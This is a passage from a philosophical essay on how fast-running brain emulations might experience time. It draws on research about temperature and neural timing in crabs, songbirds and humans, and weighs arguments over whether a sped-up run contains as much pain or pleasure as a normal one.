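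The brain might instead represent how long an event lasts by comparing it with the brain's own processes. Lee discusses this idea using two imaginary people, Slowly and Quickly. Slowly's experience of an event of a given length is the same as Quickly's experience of one twice as long. Neither has to be mistaken, because both might perceive how long events last relative to processes in their own brains, as we may perceive an object's size relative to our own bodies. If the emulated person has an internal rhythm of ten cycles per model second, she perceives the phrase as lasting ten cycles. That is correct both at biological speed, when a cycle takes 100 milliseconds, and in the fast run, when it takes a tenth of a millisecond. On this account, she never perceived the phrase as lasting a second, so the change of speed doesn't make her experience inaccurate.

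A state's clock duration could also fix how much time it represents, so that the two are always equal. Retentional states would then have far too little content, since a state lasting 30 milliseconds could represent only 30 milliseconds. This view suits a strict extensional model better, but it again implies that the emulated person is wrong about every duration and cannot discover this from her own experience.

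Internal comparison seems the best of these explanations for a subject with matched input. It explains why she judges the phrase the same way in every run, and it doesn't make her perception depend on her history or on a clock that has no effect on her. But it leaves open whether there is more to how long an experience feels than these comparisons.

### A recording and a live performance

The emulated person hears the recorded phrase normally because the recording speeds up with her. If she instead listens through a microphone to someone whistling the phrase in an ordinary room, it lasts 1,000 seconds of model time, or nearly 17 minutes. The C ends more than five minutes before the E begins, so no plausible specious present could contain all three notes.

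She probably wouldn't hear notes at all. Each vibration of a note at 440 vibrations a second would last 2.3 seconds of model time, far too slow for a copy of a human ear to hear as a pitch. For her to hear the phrase as we do, someone would have to play it within a millisecond, with this note at 440,000 vibrations a second, which is too high for any human to hear.

Her present could still feel as long to her as usual. Lockwood has suggested that the world seems to slow down in emergencies because the specious present covers less clock time than usual, so fewer outside changes fit into it. On his account, people don't notice that their present has shrunk and attribute the change to the world. Strawson likewise thinks that the felt "roominess" of the present stays the same in a crisis. Whether or not they are right about emergencies, the description fits the emulated person well. A present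 of one model second would cover a thousandth of the usual amount of whistling, while the recorded phrase would fill it as before.

Kent and Wittmann quote Husserl's suggestion that the "temporal field" always has the same extension, and ask how long it is in clock time. The question is reasonable for humans, because our brains all run at similar speeds. For the emulated person, the field could have the same extension in both runs, measured against her own thoughts and memories, but be 1,000 times shorter by the wall clock in the faster run. If she looked at that clock during the faster run, she would see its second hand take nearly 17 minutes to move from one mark to the next. She could learn from this that one of her seconds is a millisecond for the people in the room, and still hear the recorded phrase the same way.

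## Brains that are cooled, warmed or built at another size

No one can run a living brain 1,000 times faster than normal, so the nearest available tests of what a change of speed does are the smaller changes that temperature makes to the speed of neurons, and comparisons between animals with brains of very different sizes. Most of these tests measure what nervous systems do rather than what they experience, because only people can describe their experience to us.

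### Why warming a brain doesn't simply speed it up

Biologists describe how temperature affects a process by its $Q_{10}$, the factor by which its rate grows when the temperature rises by 10 °C. If the rate is $r_1$ at temperature $T_1$ and $r_2$ at $T_2$, then

$$Q_{10} = \left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)^{10/(T_2-T_1)}$$

A process with a $Q_{10}$ of 1 runs at the same rate at any temperature. In *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?*, Marder, Haddad and colleagues (2015) say that the gating of ion channels usually has a $Q_{10}$ of 2 to 3, but that some channels that sense temperature have values up to 50 or 100.

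Suppose a neuron has inward channels that make it fire and outward channels that stop it firing. The inward channels open with a time constant of 10 milliseconds and have a $Q_{10}$ of 2, while the outward channels open with a time constant of 20 milliseconds and have a $Q_{10}$ of 4. Warming the neuron by 10 °C brings both time constants to 5 milliseconds. The inward current then no longer rises faster than the outward current, so the neuron may not fire at all. On a chip with a speed-up factor of 2, the time constants would be 5 and 10 milliseconds, and the neuron would fire as before.

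Warming speeds up a circuit uniformly only if every process in it, not just the gating of its channels, has the same $Q_{10}$. In *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010) simulated 1,270 neurons that fired in regular bursts at 23.5 °C, then ran them at temperatures down to 7 °C with a $Q_{10}$ of 2 for every gate. Only about 60% burst at every temperature and burst faster when warmer. The simulation kept the membrane's capacitance and the maximum conductance of each type of channel constant, so temperature changed the speed of the gates without a matching change in how fast the membrane charged.

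### The stomach rhythm of a crab

Real nervous systems can do much better than most of those models. A crab has a cluster of about 30 neurons that times the movements of its stomach. In one of the cluster's rhythms, a pacemaker group fires first, then the LP neuron, then the PY neurons. Tang and colleagues removed the cluster from seven crabs, kept it alive in a dish and warmed it from 7 to 23 °C. The rhythm sped up about fourfold, from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles per second.

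Tang and colleagues found no significant effect of temperature on any of the five phases they measured. A neuron's phase is the delay before it starts or stops firing, divided by the length of the cycle. If a neuron started firing 40% of the way through the cycle at both temperatures, for example, it would start after about 570 milliseconds at 7 °C and 140 milliseconds at 23 °C. When they stretched the voltage recordings from different temperatures to the same length, the curves nearly coincided.

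The underlying processes did not all change by the same factor. This table shows how much each process would grow over the 16 °C range, calculated from the measured $Q_{10}$ values.

| Process | $Q_{10}$ | Growth from 7 to 23 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the rhythm | 2.32 | 3.8 times |
| Overall conductance of the LP neuron | 1.56 | 2.0 times |
| Inhibitory current into the LP neuron | 2.29 | 3.8 times |
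| Rate at which the current $I_h$ switches on | 3.36 | 7.0 times |
| Rate at which the current $I_A$ switches on | 3.00 | 5.8 times |
| Rate at which $I_A$ switches off again | 3.78 | 8.4 times |

The phases stay steady partly because some of these processes oppose each other. After other neurons inhibit the LP neuron, $I_h$ pushes it to fire again and $I_A$ delays its firing. Warming speeds up both currents, so their effects on the neuron's timing largely cancel. Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues blocked $I_h$ with caesium in *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response* (2024), and the LP neuron then fired earlier in the cycle as the temperature rose.

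*Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* describes a search for model circuits that keep their phases when warmed. Each model had 31 conductances and 24 $Q_{10}$ values, and suitable combinations existed but were virtually impossible to find at random. Crabs nevertheless evolved one, which suggests that the relative timing of these neurons matters to them, since their stomach muscles have to contract in the right order and at the right points in the cycle. This is evidence that the circuit's function depends more on the proportions of the cycle than on its absolute duration.

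It also raises a problem for the proportion view of experience. The firing pattern kept its proportions but the processes that produced it did not, so anyone who holds the view has to say which events must stay in proportion. The warm and cold circuits are rescaled copies of each other if only the firing counts, but not if the opening of channels counts too.

The rhythm breaks down above the temperatures that crabs normally meet. In a recording at 31 °C shown by Marder and colleagues, the pacemaker neurons are silent, the LP neuron is nearly silent, and the PY neurons fire steadily without rhythm. The normal pattern returned when the cluster cooled to 11 °C. The rhythm fails in different ways in different animals. *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator* (Rinberg, Taylor and Marder, 2013) reports that when the pacemaker group was isolated and heated above 23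 °C, it sped up in some preparations, slowed down in others and often stopped. The rhythm's maximum speed also varies. In crabs caught after an unusually warm winter, it reached almost 7 cycles per second at 35 °C before the rhythm failed.

According to Marder and colleagues, the crab's stomach muscles follow the circuit's rhythm less reliably above about 2 cycles per second. They also report that warming speeds up the rhythm less in a living crab than in a dish, perhaps because of feedback from the senses.

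Whole crabs may have experiences, although nobody thinks that 30 neurons in a dish do. The United Kingdom's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers crabs. In shallow summer water, a crab's temperature can swing from 8 to 24 °C within a day. If crabs feel anything, it would be surprising if they did so only when their neurons ran at one particular speed. This counts against a narrow version of the absolute-rate view, though the crab's brain may not speed up with warming as much as its stomach circuit does.

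### Cooling one part of a songbird's brain

A male zebra finch repeats a song phrase of half a second to a second, made of syllables that last about a tenth of a second each. Long and Fee (2008), in *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, cooled a brain area called HVC on both sides of the head while the birds sang. The phrase became 17 to 45% longer, depending on the bird, but the sounds changed little, unlike those on a tape played too slowly.

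Cooling HVC slowed the song almost uniformly. Each degree of cooling stretched the details within syllables by 2.9% on average, the intervals between the starts of syllables by 3.1%, and the intervals between the starts of whole phrases by 3.2%. The silent gaps stretched slightly more than the syllables. HVC sends its signals to another area, RA, which controls the neurons for the vocal muscles. Researchers had suggested that HVC timed the syllables and RA the finer details within them, in which case cooling HVC should have lengthened the syllables without changing the details.

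Long and Fee cooled RA by as much as 10 °C and found no detectable effect on the song's timing after correcting for the slight cooling this caused in HVC. In anaesthetised birds, the same cooling reduced the spontaneous firing of RA neurons by a factor of 2.5. Evidently, part of the brain can slow considerably without slowing the behaviour it helps to produce, if another part controls the timing.

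Long and Fee suggest that HVC neurons set the song's pace by firing in a chain. Each neuron fires one burst of about 6 milliseconds at a particular moment in the song and helps trigger the next, so a small extra delay at every step slows the whole chain. An average stretch of 2.8% per degree amounts to a $Q_{10}$ of only about 1.3, which is low for neurons. One possible reason is that part of the chain runs through areas that stayed warm. Long and Fee don't rule out a loop from RA through the brainstem and back to HVC.

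They also cooled HVC on one side only. The song slowed by an intermediate amount, and unevenly: some elements stretched when the left side was cold and others when the right side was. The sounds kept their order but not their proportions. The order-only and proportion views might therefore disagree about whether singing felt different to the bird. We can't find out whether it did, and hearing its own altered song might affect the bird's experience anyway.

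Cooling HVC by up to 5 °C stretched canaries' syllables, but further cooling broke many complex syllables into shorter pieces (*Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway*). Smaller changes of tempo happen naturally. Aronov and Fee (2012) found that a male finch's brain warms up when he sees a female, and that this largely explains why he sings faster to her than he does alone (*Natural Changes in Brain Temperature Underlie Variations in Song Tempo*).

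### Fever and warm baths

People can at least tell us how long things seem to last. In the early 1930s, the physiologist Hudson Hoagland was caring for his wife, who had influenza, when he noticed that time seemed to pass very slowly for her. He repeatedly asked her to count to 60 at one number per second. She generally counted faster when her temperature was higher, as Wearden recounts in *Origins and development of internal clock theories of time*. A faster internal clock would explain both observations. A person with a fever would reach 60 too soon, and the clock would tick more times during any event, making the event seem longer.

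Hoagland thought that a single chemical reaction set the pace of the internal clock, and he tried to calculate its activation energy from how fast people counted. Later experiments gave other values. Hancock (1993), in *Body temperature influences on time perception*, points out that a single reaction should produce the same relation between temperature and timing in everyone, and that earlier studies gave reason to doubt that the relation is the same.

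Body temperature does seem to affect subjective time. *Feeling the heat* (Wearden and Penton-Voak, 1995) reviewed experiments going back to 1927 that warmed people with heated rooms, helmets, baths and electric currents. Subjective time ran faster in almost all of the studies that raised body temperature, and slower in the few that lowered it. Most of the tasks covered less than 100 seconds and probably involved counting. Temperature had no effect when people were asked without warning how long a past period had lasted, so it may affect deliberate timing more than the general sense of how long something took. Wearden and Penton-Voak considered arousal the most promising explanation.

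If a fever sped up the whole brain, it should speed up other mental processes along with the internal clock. Van Maanen, van der Mijn and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Core body temperature speeds up temporal processing and choice behavior under deadlines* by immersing volunteers up to the neck in water at 38 °C. By the end of the bath, the volunteers reproduced a previously learned interval as shorter. They were also faster at deciding which of two squares was flickering more often, but mainly because they settled for less evidence, according to a model of their choices. They did not systematically gather evidence faster, and in the warm bath the people whose intervals shrank the most tended to gather it more slowly.

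A uniformly faster brain would not do that. But the test is weak, because one degree of warming speeds up a process with a $Q_{10}$ of 2.3 by less than 9%. The bath also raised the volunteers' heart rates, so van Maanen and colleagues could not separate the effect of heat from that of arousal.

### Cold and the loss of consciousness

Cold can make people unconscious. *Accidental hypothermia–an update* sets out a scale, used by rescuers, on which people are typically conscious and shivering at a core temperature of 32 to 35 °C, have impaired consciousness between 28 and 32 °C, and are unconscious below 28 °C. With a $Q_{10}$ of 2.3, a process at 28 °C runs at a little under half its normal speed. A defender of the absolute-rate view could therefore claim that experience stops when the brain slows to about half its normal speed.

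Cold does more than slow the brain. At 28 °C, a process with a $Q_{10}$ of 2 runs at 54% of its normal rate and one with a $Q_{10}$ of 4 at 29%, so the relative timing of processes that normally work together changes. Cold also weakens the heartbeat and breathing, which reduces the brain's supply of blood and oxygen. Any of these changes could stop a brain from working, whatever its overall speed.

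Slowing and loss of function should also look different. A person whose whole brain ran at half speed would speak slowly but make sense, and would hear everyone else talking twice as fast as usual. People can follow recorded speech at nearly that speed, so a twofold mismatch with the world should not make anyone unconscious. Yet people with moderate hypothermia slur their words, become confused and make bad decisions, and some undress despite the cold. Giving them twice as long to answer doesn't restore their judgement, so their brains are malfunctioning as well as slowing down.

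The temperature at which people lose consciousness also varies more than we would expect if consciousness failed at a fixed critical speed. *An evaluation of the Swiss staging model for hypothermia using hospital cases* reports that core temperature matched the expected stage in only about half of the published cases its researchers had examined earlier, and that patients were generally colder than their condition implied. This evidence is limited because doctors are more likely to publish remarkable cases, and because injuries or alcohol can affect consciousness at any temperature. Surgeons cool some patients before stopping their circulation, but those patients are already under anaesthesia, so we can't tell from them when cold alone would cause unconsciousness.

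A cleaner experiment would slow every process in a human brain by the same factor and leave its blood supply intact, but no known drug or method of cooling does this. Hypothermia therefore shows that a human brain needs to stay near its normal temperature to support consciousness, but not that people lose consciousness because their brains run more slowly.

### Flicker and the speed of animal vision

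Speed differs more between species, at least in the senses. Researchers often measure the critical flicker fusion frequency, the lowest rate at which a flashing light looks steady. It is about 60 flashes per second in humans, 146 in the pied flycatcher, a small bird that catches insects in flight, and 200 to 350 in some insects. *A flashing light may not be that flashy*, a systematic review, found values as low as 0.57 for a land snail. The highest value, 300 to 500, came from a beetle's heat-sensing organ, and the researchers who measured it did not consider it accurate.

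*Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information* (Healy and colleagues, 2013) compared vertebrates from sharks to mammals and found that small animals with fast metabolisms tend to see faster flicker. Size and metabolism don't explain everything, though. *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds* (2016) used the flycatcher's weight and energy use to calculate an expected limit of 95 flashes per second. The measured limit was about one and a half times that, presumably because catching flies requires unusually fast vision.

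The same paper comes with a film of two blowflies chasing each other, first at normal speed and then slowed down to suggest how they might look to a flycatcher. The slowed film shows us details that the bird can see at normal speed and we can't, but it may mislead us about how long the chase seems to the bird. A camera that takes more pictures per second records a movement in finer steps without making the movement longer, and a flycatcher may likewise see the chase in finer steps without it seeming longer.

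Human senses show that the precision of timing can vary without changing the pace of experience. Hearing can distinguish events much closer together in time than sight can, yet sounds don't seem to last longer than sights. There is also no sign that days feel longer to people who can see unusually fast flicker.

Many animal figures also come from electrodes on the eye, which can respond to flicker that the animal doesn't perceive. The fastest flicker the eye can follow also depends on how bright the light is. A high value shows that the early stages of vision are fast, but not that the animal's whole nervous system is a sped-up version of ours or that the animal has any experience.

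### Brain rhythms in large and small mammals

Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer (2013), in *Scaling Brain Size, Keeping Timing*, compared mammals whose brains differ in volume by a factor of 17,000 and found that most brain rhythms have similar frequencies in all of them. Sleep spindles, for example, which are short bursts of waves during sleep, have much the same frequency and shape in rats, rabbits, cats and people. This suggests that small animals are not simply running faster, since their brain waves should then be faster too. *The brain timewise* notes that heartbeat and breathing, by contrast, are slower in larger animals.

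A larger brain needs special adaptations to keep the same rhythms. A brain with 17,000 times the volume is about 26 times as long, so if signals travelled at the same speed, a 10-millisecond trip would take 260 milliseconds. Large brains reduce this delay with more long-distance shortcuts and with thicker, better insulated axons, which carry signals faster. These take up space. White matter, which consists mostly of such axons, fills 6% of the neocortex (the outer part of the brain) in hedgehogs and over 40% in humans. Slow waves of activity cross the human cortex at 1.2 to 7 metres per second, compared with 0.02 to 0.1 metres per second in rats.

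Insects have a similar solution within a single cell. Cuntz, Forstner and colleagues (2013), in *Preserving Neural Function under Extreme Scaling*, compared a neuron in blowflies with its counterpart in fruit flies, which is about a quarter of the size in each dimension. Differences in the membrane keep the signal delays the same in both, although the neuron's shape alone would not preserve the way signals travel through it.

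These adaptations suggest that absolute timing is useful. Buzsáki and colleagues offer several reasons. A neuron can combine signals only if they arrive within a certain time, the chemical reactions behind learning have their own pace, and muscle proteins contract at similar speeds in all mammals. These are all reasons to keep brain activity in step with molecules, muscles or the outside world. They support the coupling view's claim that timing matters to cognition, but would no longer apply if the molecules, muscles and world sped up along with the brain.

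A simpler explanation is that mammals inherited the same channels and receptors, and so the same rhythms. Buzsáki and colleagues reply that brains can change their timing when they need to, since breathing rates range from one breath every two minutes in large aquatic mammals to 100 a minute in mice. This only partly answers the objection, because breathing is slow compared with any ion channel, so its rate can vary without new proteins. A rhythm of 40 cycles per second depends much more directly on how quickly synapses act. Shared chemistry probably explains the speed of the fast rhythms, while the thicker axons show that preserving that speed was valuable.

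The theta rhythm of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, is an exception. It runs at 6 to 10 cycles per second in rodents, 4 to 6 in carnivores and 1 to 4 in humans. Buzsáki and colleagues speculate that the hippocampus grew as a single densely connected unit, so longer signal delays slowed the rhythm. Humans have experience, and most researchers think rats do too, so experience can't require theta to have one exact frequency. We can learn little from this comparison about whether experience requires exact frequencies in rhythms that hardly vary between species.

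### How far temperature could take a brain

A fourfold change, like that of the crab's stomach rhythm, is two doublings of speed, and a thousandfold change is about ten. Speeding up a process with a $Q_{10}$ of 2.3 by a factor of 1,000 would take 83 °C of warming. That would bring a human brain to 120 °C, far above the temperature at which its proteins lose their shape. Slowing it by the same factor would mean cooling it to −46 °C, when most of its water would be ice.

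## Whether a faster run contains as much experience

A fast run and a slow run of the same brain may contain different amounts of experience, even if both contain some. Suppose a brain emulation has experience at any speed and spends one model hour in steady pain. At a speed-up factor of 1,000, the hour takes 3.6 seconds. The emulated person has the same thoughts as she would at biological speed, and afterwards she remembers an hour of pain. The fast run might be as bad for her as an ordinary hour of pain, or only as bad as 3.6 seconds of it.

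### The case for counting subjective time

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect that digital minds could think thousands, perhaps millions, of times faster than humans. If such a mind lives through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, they think we should use subjective time to measure how much well-being it gains from a longer life. This is one of their reasons for thinking that digital minds could benefit far more than humans from the same resources.

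Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, state the principle more directly, though they put it forward tentatively. Running the same computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience. They calculate the duration of an experience by multiplying wall-clock time by the speed of the computation, which for the fast run gives

$$3.6 \text{ seconds} \times 1{,}000 = 1 \text{ hour}$$

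They also hold that two runs of a program contain twice as much experience as one. A machine that repeated the fast run for an hour of clock time would therefore produce 1,000 hours of pain.

Many people share the intuition behind this principle. Lee imagines a choice between two painful sessions that each last an hour by the clock and are equally intense throughout. In one, every process in your brain runs at twice its normal speed. He thinks the common-sense choice is the session at normal speed, because an hour with the faster brain would be like two ordinary hours of pain.

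*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a draft based on a master's thesis in bioethics, borrows an example from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. You take off a headset and discover that your whole life so far was an arcade game that lasted a few minutes. It is hard to believe that those decades counted for only a few minutes of well-being. You really went through every event in the game, unlike in a case where the machine gives you false memories of a long life. But someone who measures well-being by the clock can agree that every event happened and disagree only about how much each moment adds to the total.

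### What it means for pain to feel long

Mogensen argues that no known account of felt duration makes it plausible that felt duration matters in itself. Judged duration is only a belief about how long something lasted, so anyone who thinks subjective time matters must mean felt duration.

Psychologists have had trouble separating felt duration from judged duration. They can ask people how fast time seemed to pass as well as how long something lasted. Mogensen cites experiments by Sylvie Droit-Volet, John Wearden and others in which the answers to these questions were unrelated for sounds of up to half a minute, but related for longer periods. This suggests that the two are different things. But Wearden and his colleagues suspect that many people who say time flew have only looked at a clock and found that it was later than they thought.

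These reports are also about time passing faster or slower than is usual for the person. An emulated person who had always run at 1,000 times biological speed, in equally fast surroundings, would notice nothing unusual. Mogensen therefore suggests finding out what changes in a person's mind when time seems to slow down, then comparing the normal level of that variable in different minds. He considers two candidates, the speed of thought and the number of separate experiences in a given time.

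### Thoughts that outrun events

Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips both explain felt duration by comparing thoughts with outside events. If you have many more thoughts than usual while a car skids, the skid seems to last longer. Phillips seems to think we are directly aware of the extra thoughts. Arstila thinks we notice them through what we can do, such as how often we can shift our attention or begin a new action.

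Their main evidence comes from emergencies. In the 1970s Russell Noyes and Roy Kletti interviewed people who had survived life-threatening danger, and most reported that their thoughts had sped up. One said he thought so fast that his movements seemed extremely slow by comparison.

Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman tested whether fear also makes vision faster in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?* (2007). They dropped volunteers backwards from an amusement park tower into a net, a fall of 31 metres that took 2.49 seconds. Each volunteer wore a forearm display that rapidly alternated between a number and its negative image. Above a certain rate, the two images blend and the number disappears. The experimenters set each display slightly too fast for that volunteer to read on the ground, so anyone who really saw the world in slow motion should have been able to read it during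 the fall.

Seven volunteers also estimated how long the fall took by starting and stopping a stopwatch. They did this once while imagining their own fall, after watching someone else's, and again after falling themselves. The average estimate rose from 2.17 to 2.96 seconds, an increase of 36%. If their vision had sped up by as much, they should have read about 79% of the digits correctly, but they did no better than people who took the same test on the ground.

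Stetson and colleagues suggest that frightening events leave richer memories, which make the events seem longer in retrospect. Arstila and Phillips can accept the visual result because their theory requires thoughts, but not perception, to speed up. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, since it measured neither how fast the volunteers were thinking nor how long the fall felt while it lasted. The 36% difference is also less impressive than it sounds, because the first estimate was 13% too short and the second 19% too long.

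Other studies of fear give mixed results. According to *The mind's clock in sport*, novice skydivers who reported more fear remembered their jump as longer, while those who reported more excitement remembered it as shorter. But *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect* reports that fear didn't change how fast time seemed to pass, and that anxiety about an uncertain threat made it seem to pass more quickly.

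Mogensen finds the speed-of-thought theory plausible but thinks it makes felt duration unimportant. A pain doesn't seem worse merely because your thoughts and memories move faster relative to events around you. Racing thoughts might make you dread the pain or pay more attention to it, but that would probably make it worse by making it more intense.

Someone could reply that we already care about felt duration, so if it turns out to be the speed of thought, we should care about the speed of thought. Mogensen answers that we wanted a theory of felt duration because our idea of it was so hazy. If the theory identifies felt duration with something that seems unimportant, we have reason to doubt that felt duration was ever important.

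This argument works better for emergencies than for the fast run. A frightened driver's thoughts may speed up while the process that produces her pain continues at its usual rate, but in the fast run that process speeds up too. So we could agree that racing thoughts alone don't make a pain worse and still believe that 3.6 seconds of the fast run contain an hour of pain.

### Counting the frames of experience

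Carla Merino-Rajme assumes that experience comes in separate units, each of which fills one specious present. On her theory, we experience each unit as taking one subjective unit of time, and an event feels longer if it takes up more units. She thinks we keep a rough count of them. Mogensen calls the units frames, and thinks their number can determine how long an event feels even if we aren't aware of them. He takes the experiments from Herzog's laboratory as evidence that ordinary experience comes in frames.

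If frames speed up with everything else, the fast run contains as many frames as an ordinary hour. To conclude that it also contains as much pain, we need to explain why dividing a pain into more frames would make it worse. Mogensen points out that a mind with continuous experience seems possible, and we couldn't measure its pain by counting frames. If we instead counted each period of uninterrupted consciousness as one experience, eight hours of pain between two periods of unconsciousness would be no worse than one second.

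One possible explanation is that more frames capture more detail. Suppose a pain alternates between intensities of 2 and 8, and its badness is the square of its intensity. If a mind feels each level separately, the pain's average badness is 34, halfway between 4 and 64. If slower frames blend the two levels into a steady 5, the badness is only 25. As Mogensen notes, nobody knows whether pains blend like this, and the explanation doesn't apply to a steady pain. It also wouldn't distinguish the fast run from the slow one, because the changes in the emulated person's pain speed up along with her frames.

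The other explanation assumes that we are unconscious between frames. Suppose each moment of pain lasts $x$ milliseconds and a gap of $y$ milliseconds follows it. Pain then fills only part of the time:

$$\frac{x}{x+y}$$

If the frames come faster but each moment of pain stays the same length, the gaps shrink and pain fills more of each second. That would clearly be worse. But the pain can't fill more than all of the time, so it can increase by at most a factor of

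$$\frac{x+y}{x} = 1 + \frac{y}{x}$$

Nobody knows the values of $x$ and $y$, or whether the gaps exist. The table uses illustrative values for a brain that produces ten frames a second.

| Moment of pain ($x$) | Gap ($y$) | Largest possible increase | Most ordinary pain that could fit into 3.6 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 ms | 10 ms | 1.1 times | 4 seconds |
| 50 ms | 50 ms | 2 times | 7.2 seconds |
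| 10 ms | 90 ms | 10 times | 36 seconds |
| 0.1 ms | 99.9 ms | 1,000 times | 1 hour |

The fast run could contain as much pain as an ordinary hour only if we were unconscious for at least 99.9% of our waking lives. Uniform rescaling shortens the moments of pain and the gaps between them by the same factor. Pain would therefore fill the same share of the 3.6 seconds as it does of an ordinary hour, and the total would be 1,000 times smaller.

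Mogensen's main objection is that this explanation doesn't make felt duration important. The pain is worse only because it fills more clock time.

### Simone's simulated lives

We seem not to need a theory of felt duration to judge Simone's case, in which people simulate her recorded life at various speeds. Her copies can't tell how fast they are running, so it is natural to think their lives contain equal amounts of pleasure and pain. Mogensen examines two arguments for this conclusion.

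One argument is that experiences must be equally good or bad if their subjects can't tell them apart. To apply this to runs of different lengths, we must decide which moments to compare. If we match moments by clock time, the lives are very different, because after half an hour one copy may be middle-aged while another is half an hour old. If we match them by subjective time, we have already assumed that subjective time is what counts. We could instead say that two experiences are indistinguishable if their moments can be paired so that the subject can't tell apart the two moments in any pair.

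Mogensen rejects this last version with an example. One mind exists for exactly one second, in constant pain, and remembers only the last few milliseconds. Another is the same but exists for two seconds. If we pair each time $t$ in the shorter pain with time $2t$ in the longer one, every moment has an exact match. The pains are therefore indistinguishable under this definition, but the two-second pain is surely worse.

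He is right that such indistinguishability doesn't guarantee equal badness. But if both minds run at the same speed, the longer-lived one also does twice as much processing, so Shulman and Bostrom would agree that its pain is worse. To separate clock time from the amount of processing, the two-second mind would have to run the other mind's process at half speed, and then it is much less obvious that the two-second mind's pain is worse. Defenders of subjective time could also require that paired moments come from the same steps of the same process, which is true of Simone's copies but not of two minds running at the same speed for different lengths of time.

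The other argument is that all of Simone's copies perform the same computation, and Turing's definition of a computation doesn't include how long it takes. Mogensen replies that this is a known limitation of the definition, so it doesn't show that duration is irrelevant to experience. Philosophers who think the mind is a computer often add assumptions about timing when they apply their models to real brains. A full account of experience would also have to explain how it unfolds in time.

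This is a good answer to the argument from computation, but we can describe the case without mentioning computation. Suppose two identical brains go through the same physical events, one of them in half the time. Many people would still say both brains contain the same amount of pleasure and pain. They are judging the case directly, so pointing out what a model omits doesn't show they are wrong. Others may judge it differently, since it is also natural to think a pain is worse if it lasts longer.

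Measuring by the clock also has strange consequences. At 1/2,400 of biological speed, an hour of happiness takes 100 days. If clock time is the right measure, moving an emulated person to a computer that slow would make the hour 2,400 times as valuable for her without adding any thoughts or feelings. Doctors could also reduce her suffering during an operation by speeding up the computer, although she would still experience every moment of the operation. These results remain strange despite Mogensen's arguments, but he doesn't claim to have shown that no better theory of felt duration exists.

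### Measuring by the subject's own time

*The Subject in Subjective Time* tries to explain why a faster run might contain more well-being per second. It contrasts two views of value. On the "container view", pleasure and pain are good or bad in themselves, and people are the places where they occur. On the "subject view", the person matters first, and pleasure and pain matter because they happen to her. Someone who holds the subject view could measure well-being against how much of the person's mental life has passed, instead of against clock time.

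If $E(t)$ is how good or bad an experience is at clock time $t$, and $T(t)$ is the amount of the subject's own time that has passed, the two measures are

$$W_{\text{clock}} = \int E(t)\,dt \qquad W_{\text{subject}} = \int E(t)\,T'(t)\,dt$$

where $T'(t)$ is the rate at which the subject's time passes. For a steady pain with a badness of 1 per second, the clock measure of the fast run is 3.6. With $T'$ equal to 1,000, the subject measure is 3,600, the same as for an hour at biological speed.

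The formula shows how to use subjective time but not why we should. The draft argues that clock time would be a strange way to measure other mental activity. A slowed-down brain doesn't process more of a hormone just because each molecule takes longer. We could likewise measure experience by how much of a process has taken place. But we measure some things by clock time. A pianist who plays a piece at half speed plays the same number of notes, but her fingers spend twice as long on the keys. The disagreement is about whether an amount of pain is more like the number of notes or the time on the keys.

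According to the draft, Mogensen has objected that we may be our feelings rather than our thoughts. The speed of someone's thoughts would then be the wrong measure of how much of her life has passed. The objection is serious if only her thoughts speed up. In the fast run, however, the processes behind her thoughts and feelings speed up together, so $T'$ is the same whichever we choose.

### Whether experience has natural units

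Lee asks whether there is an objective number of bits per second entering someone's conscious mind. We could count the yes-or-no questions needed to find out what the person perceives, or measure how finely they can divide time, and these measures can give different answers. He also doubts that either one measures felt duration. When you close your eyes, far less information reaches you, but time doesn't seem to pass faster.

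The choice of unit matters little when we compare two runs of the same emulation. Both have the same total number of spikes, thoughts and bits, so the fast run has 1,000 times as many of each per second. The choice matters much more when we compare different kinds of mind. A bird might have more visual frames per second than a person but fewer thoughts, and we would need to know which to count. Mogensen compares this to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

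Lee himself goes further and rejects any scale of felt duration. He therefore thinks a long stretch of experience feels only as long as it seems in retrospect. The two painful sessions in his example are equally long by the clock, and the pain is equally intense at each moment, so he concludes that the pains themselves may not differ in any relevant way, even though the person with the faster brain would have more thoughts and might remember a longer session.

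Lee admits that this conflicts with common sense. If a doctor promised to make you remember a long pain as short, you would dread it almost as much. Lee also thinks that an experience's clock duration isn't part of what it is like, so five minutes of constant pain and 15 minutes of the same pain don't differ intrinsically in how they feel. Mogensen's example pairs the moments of two pains in the same way, but Mogensen assumes that the longer pain is worse. Lee instead accepts that we may have to rethink how we measure pleasure and pain. If he is right, the question of whether a faster run contains as much experience may have no straightforward answer.

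### What the views on timing imply about amount

The order-only and proportion views imply that the fast run has the same kind of experience as the slow one, but neither includes a rule for measuring how much experience a run contains. If each step contributes a fixed amount, the two runs contain the same amount of pain. If each state contributes in proportion to how long it lasts, the fast run contains a thousandth as much. The coupling view leaves the same choice open when the surroundings speed up along with the emulation.

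Integrated information theory doesn't settle the matter either. Uniform rescaling leaves the $\Phi$ of each state unchanged, but a total for the whole hour could be calculated in different ways. Summing $\Phi$ over all the states would give the same total for both runs, while multiplying $\Phi$ by clock time would give a smaller total for the faster run.

Salom's claim that an experience lasts as long as the physical process behind it supports measuring the amount of experience by clock time. So does the strict rule that an experience must last as long as the events it presents seem to last, since the fast run doesn't contain an hour-long experience. On the absolute-rate view, experience needs a certain speed, so the fast run may contain no pain at all. But someone who holds this view still has to decide how to compare two speeds within the permitted range.

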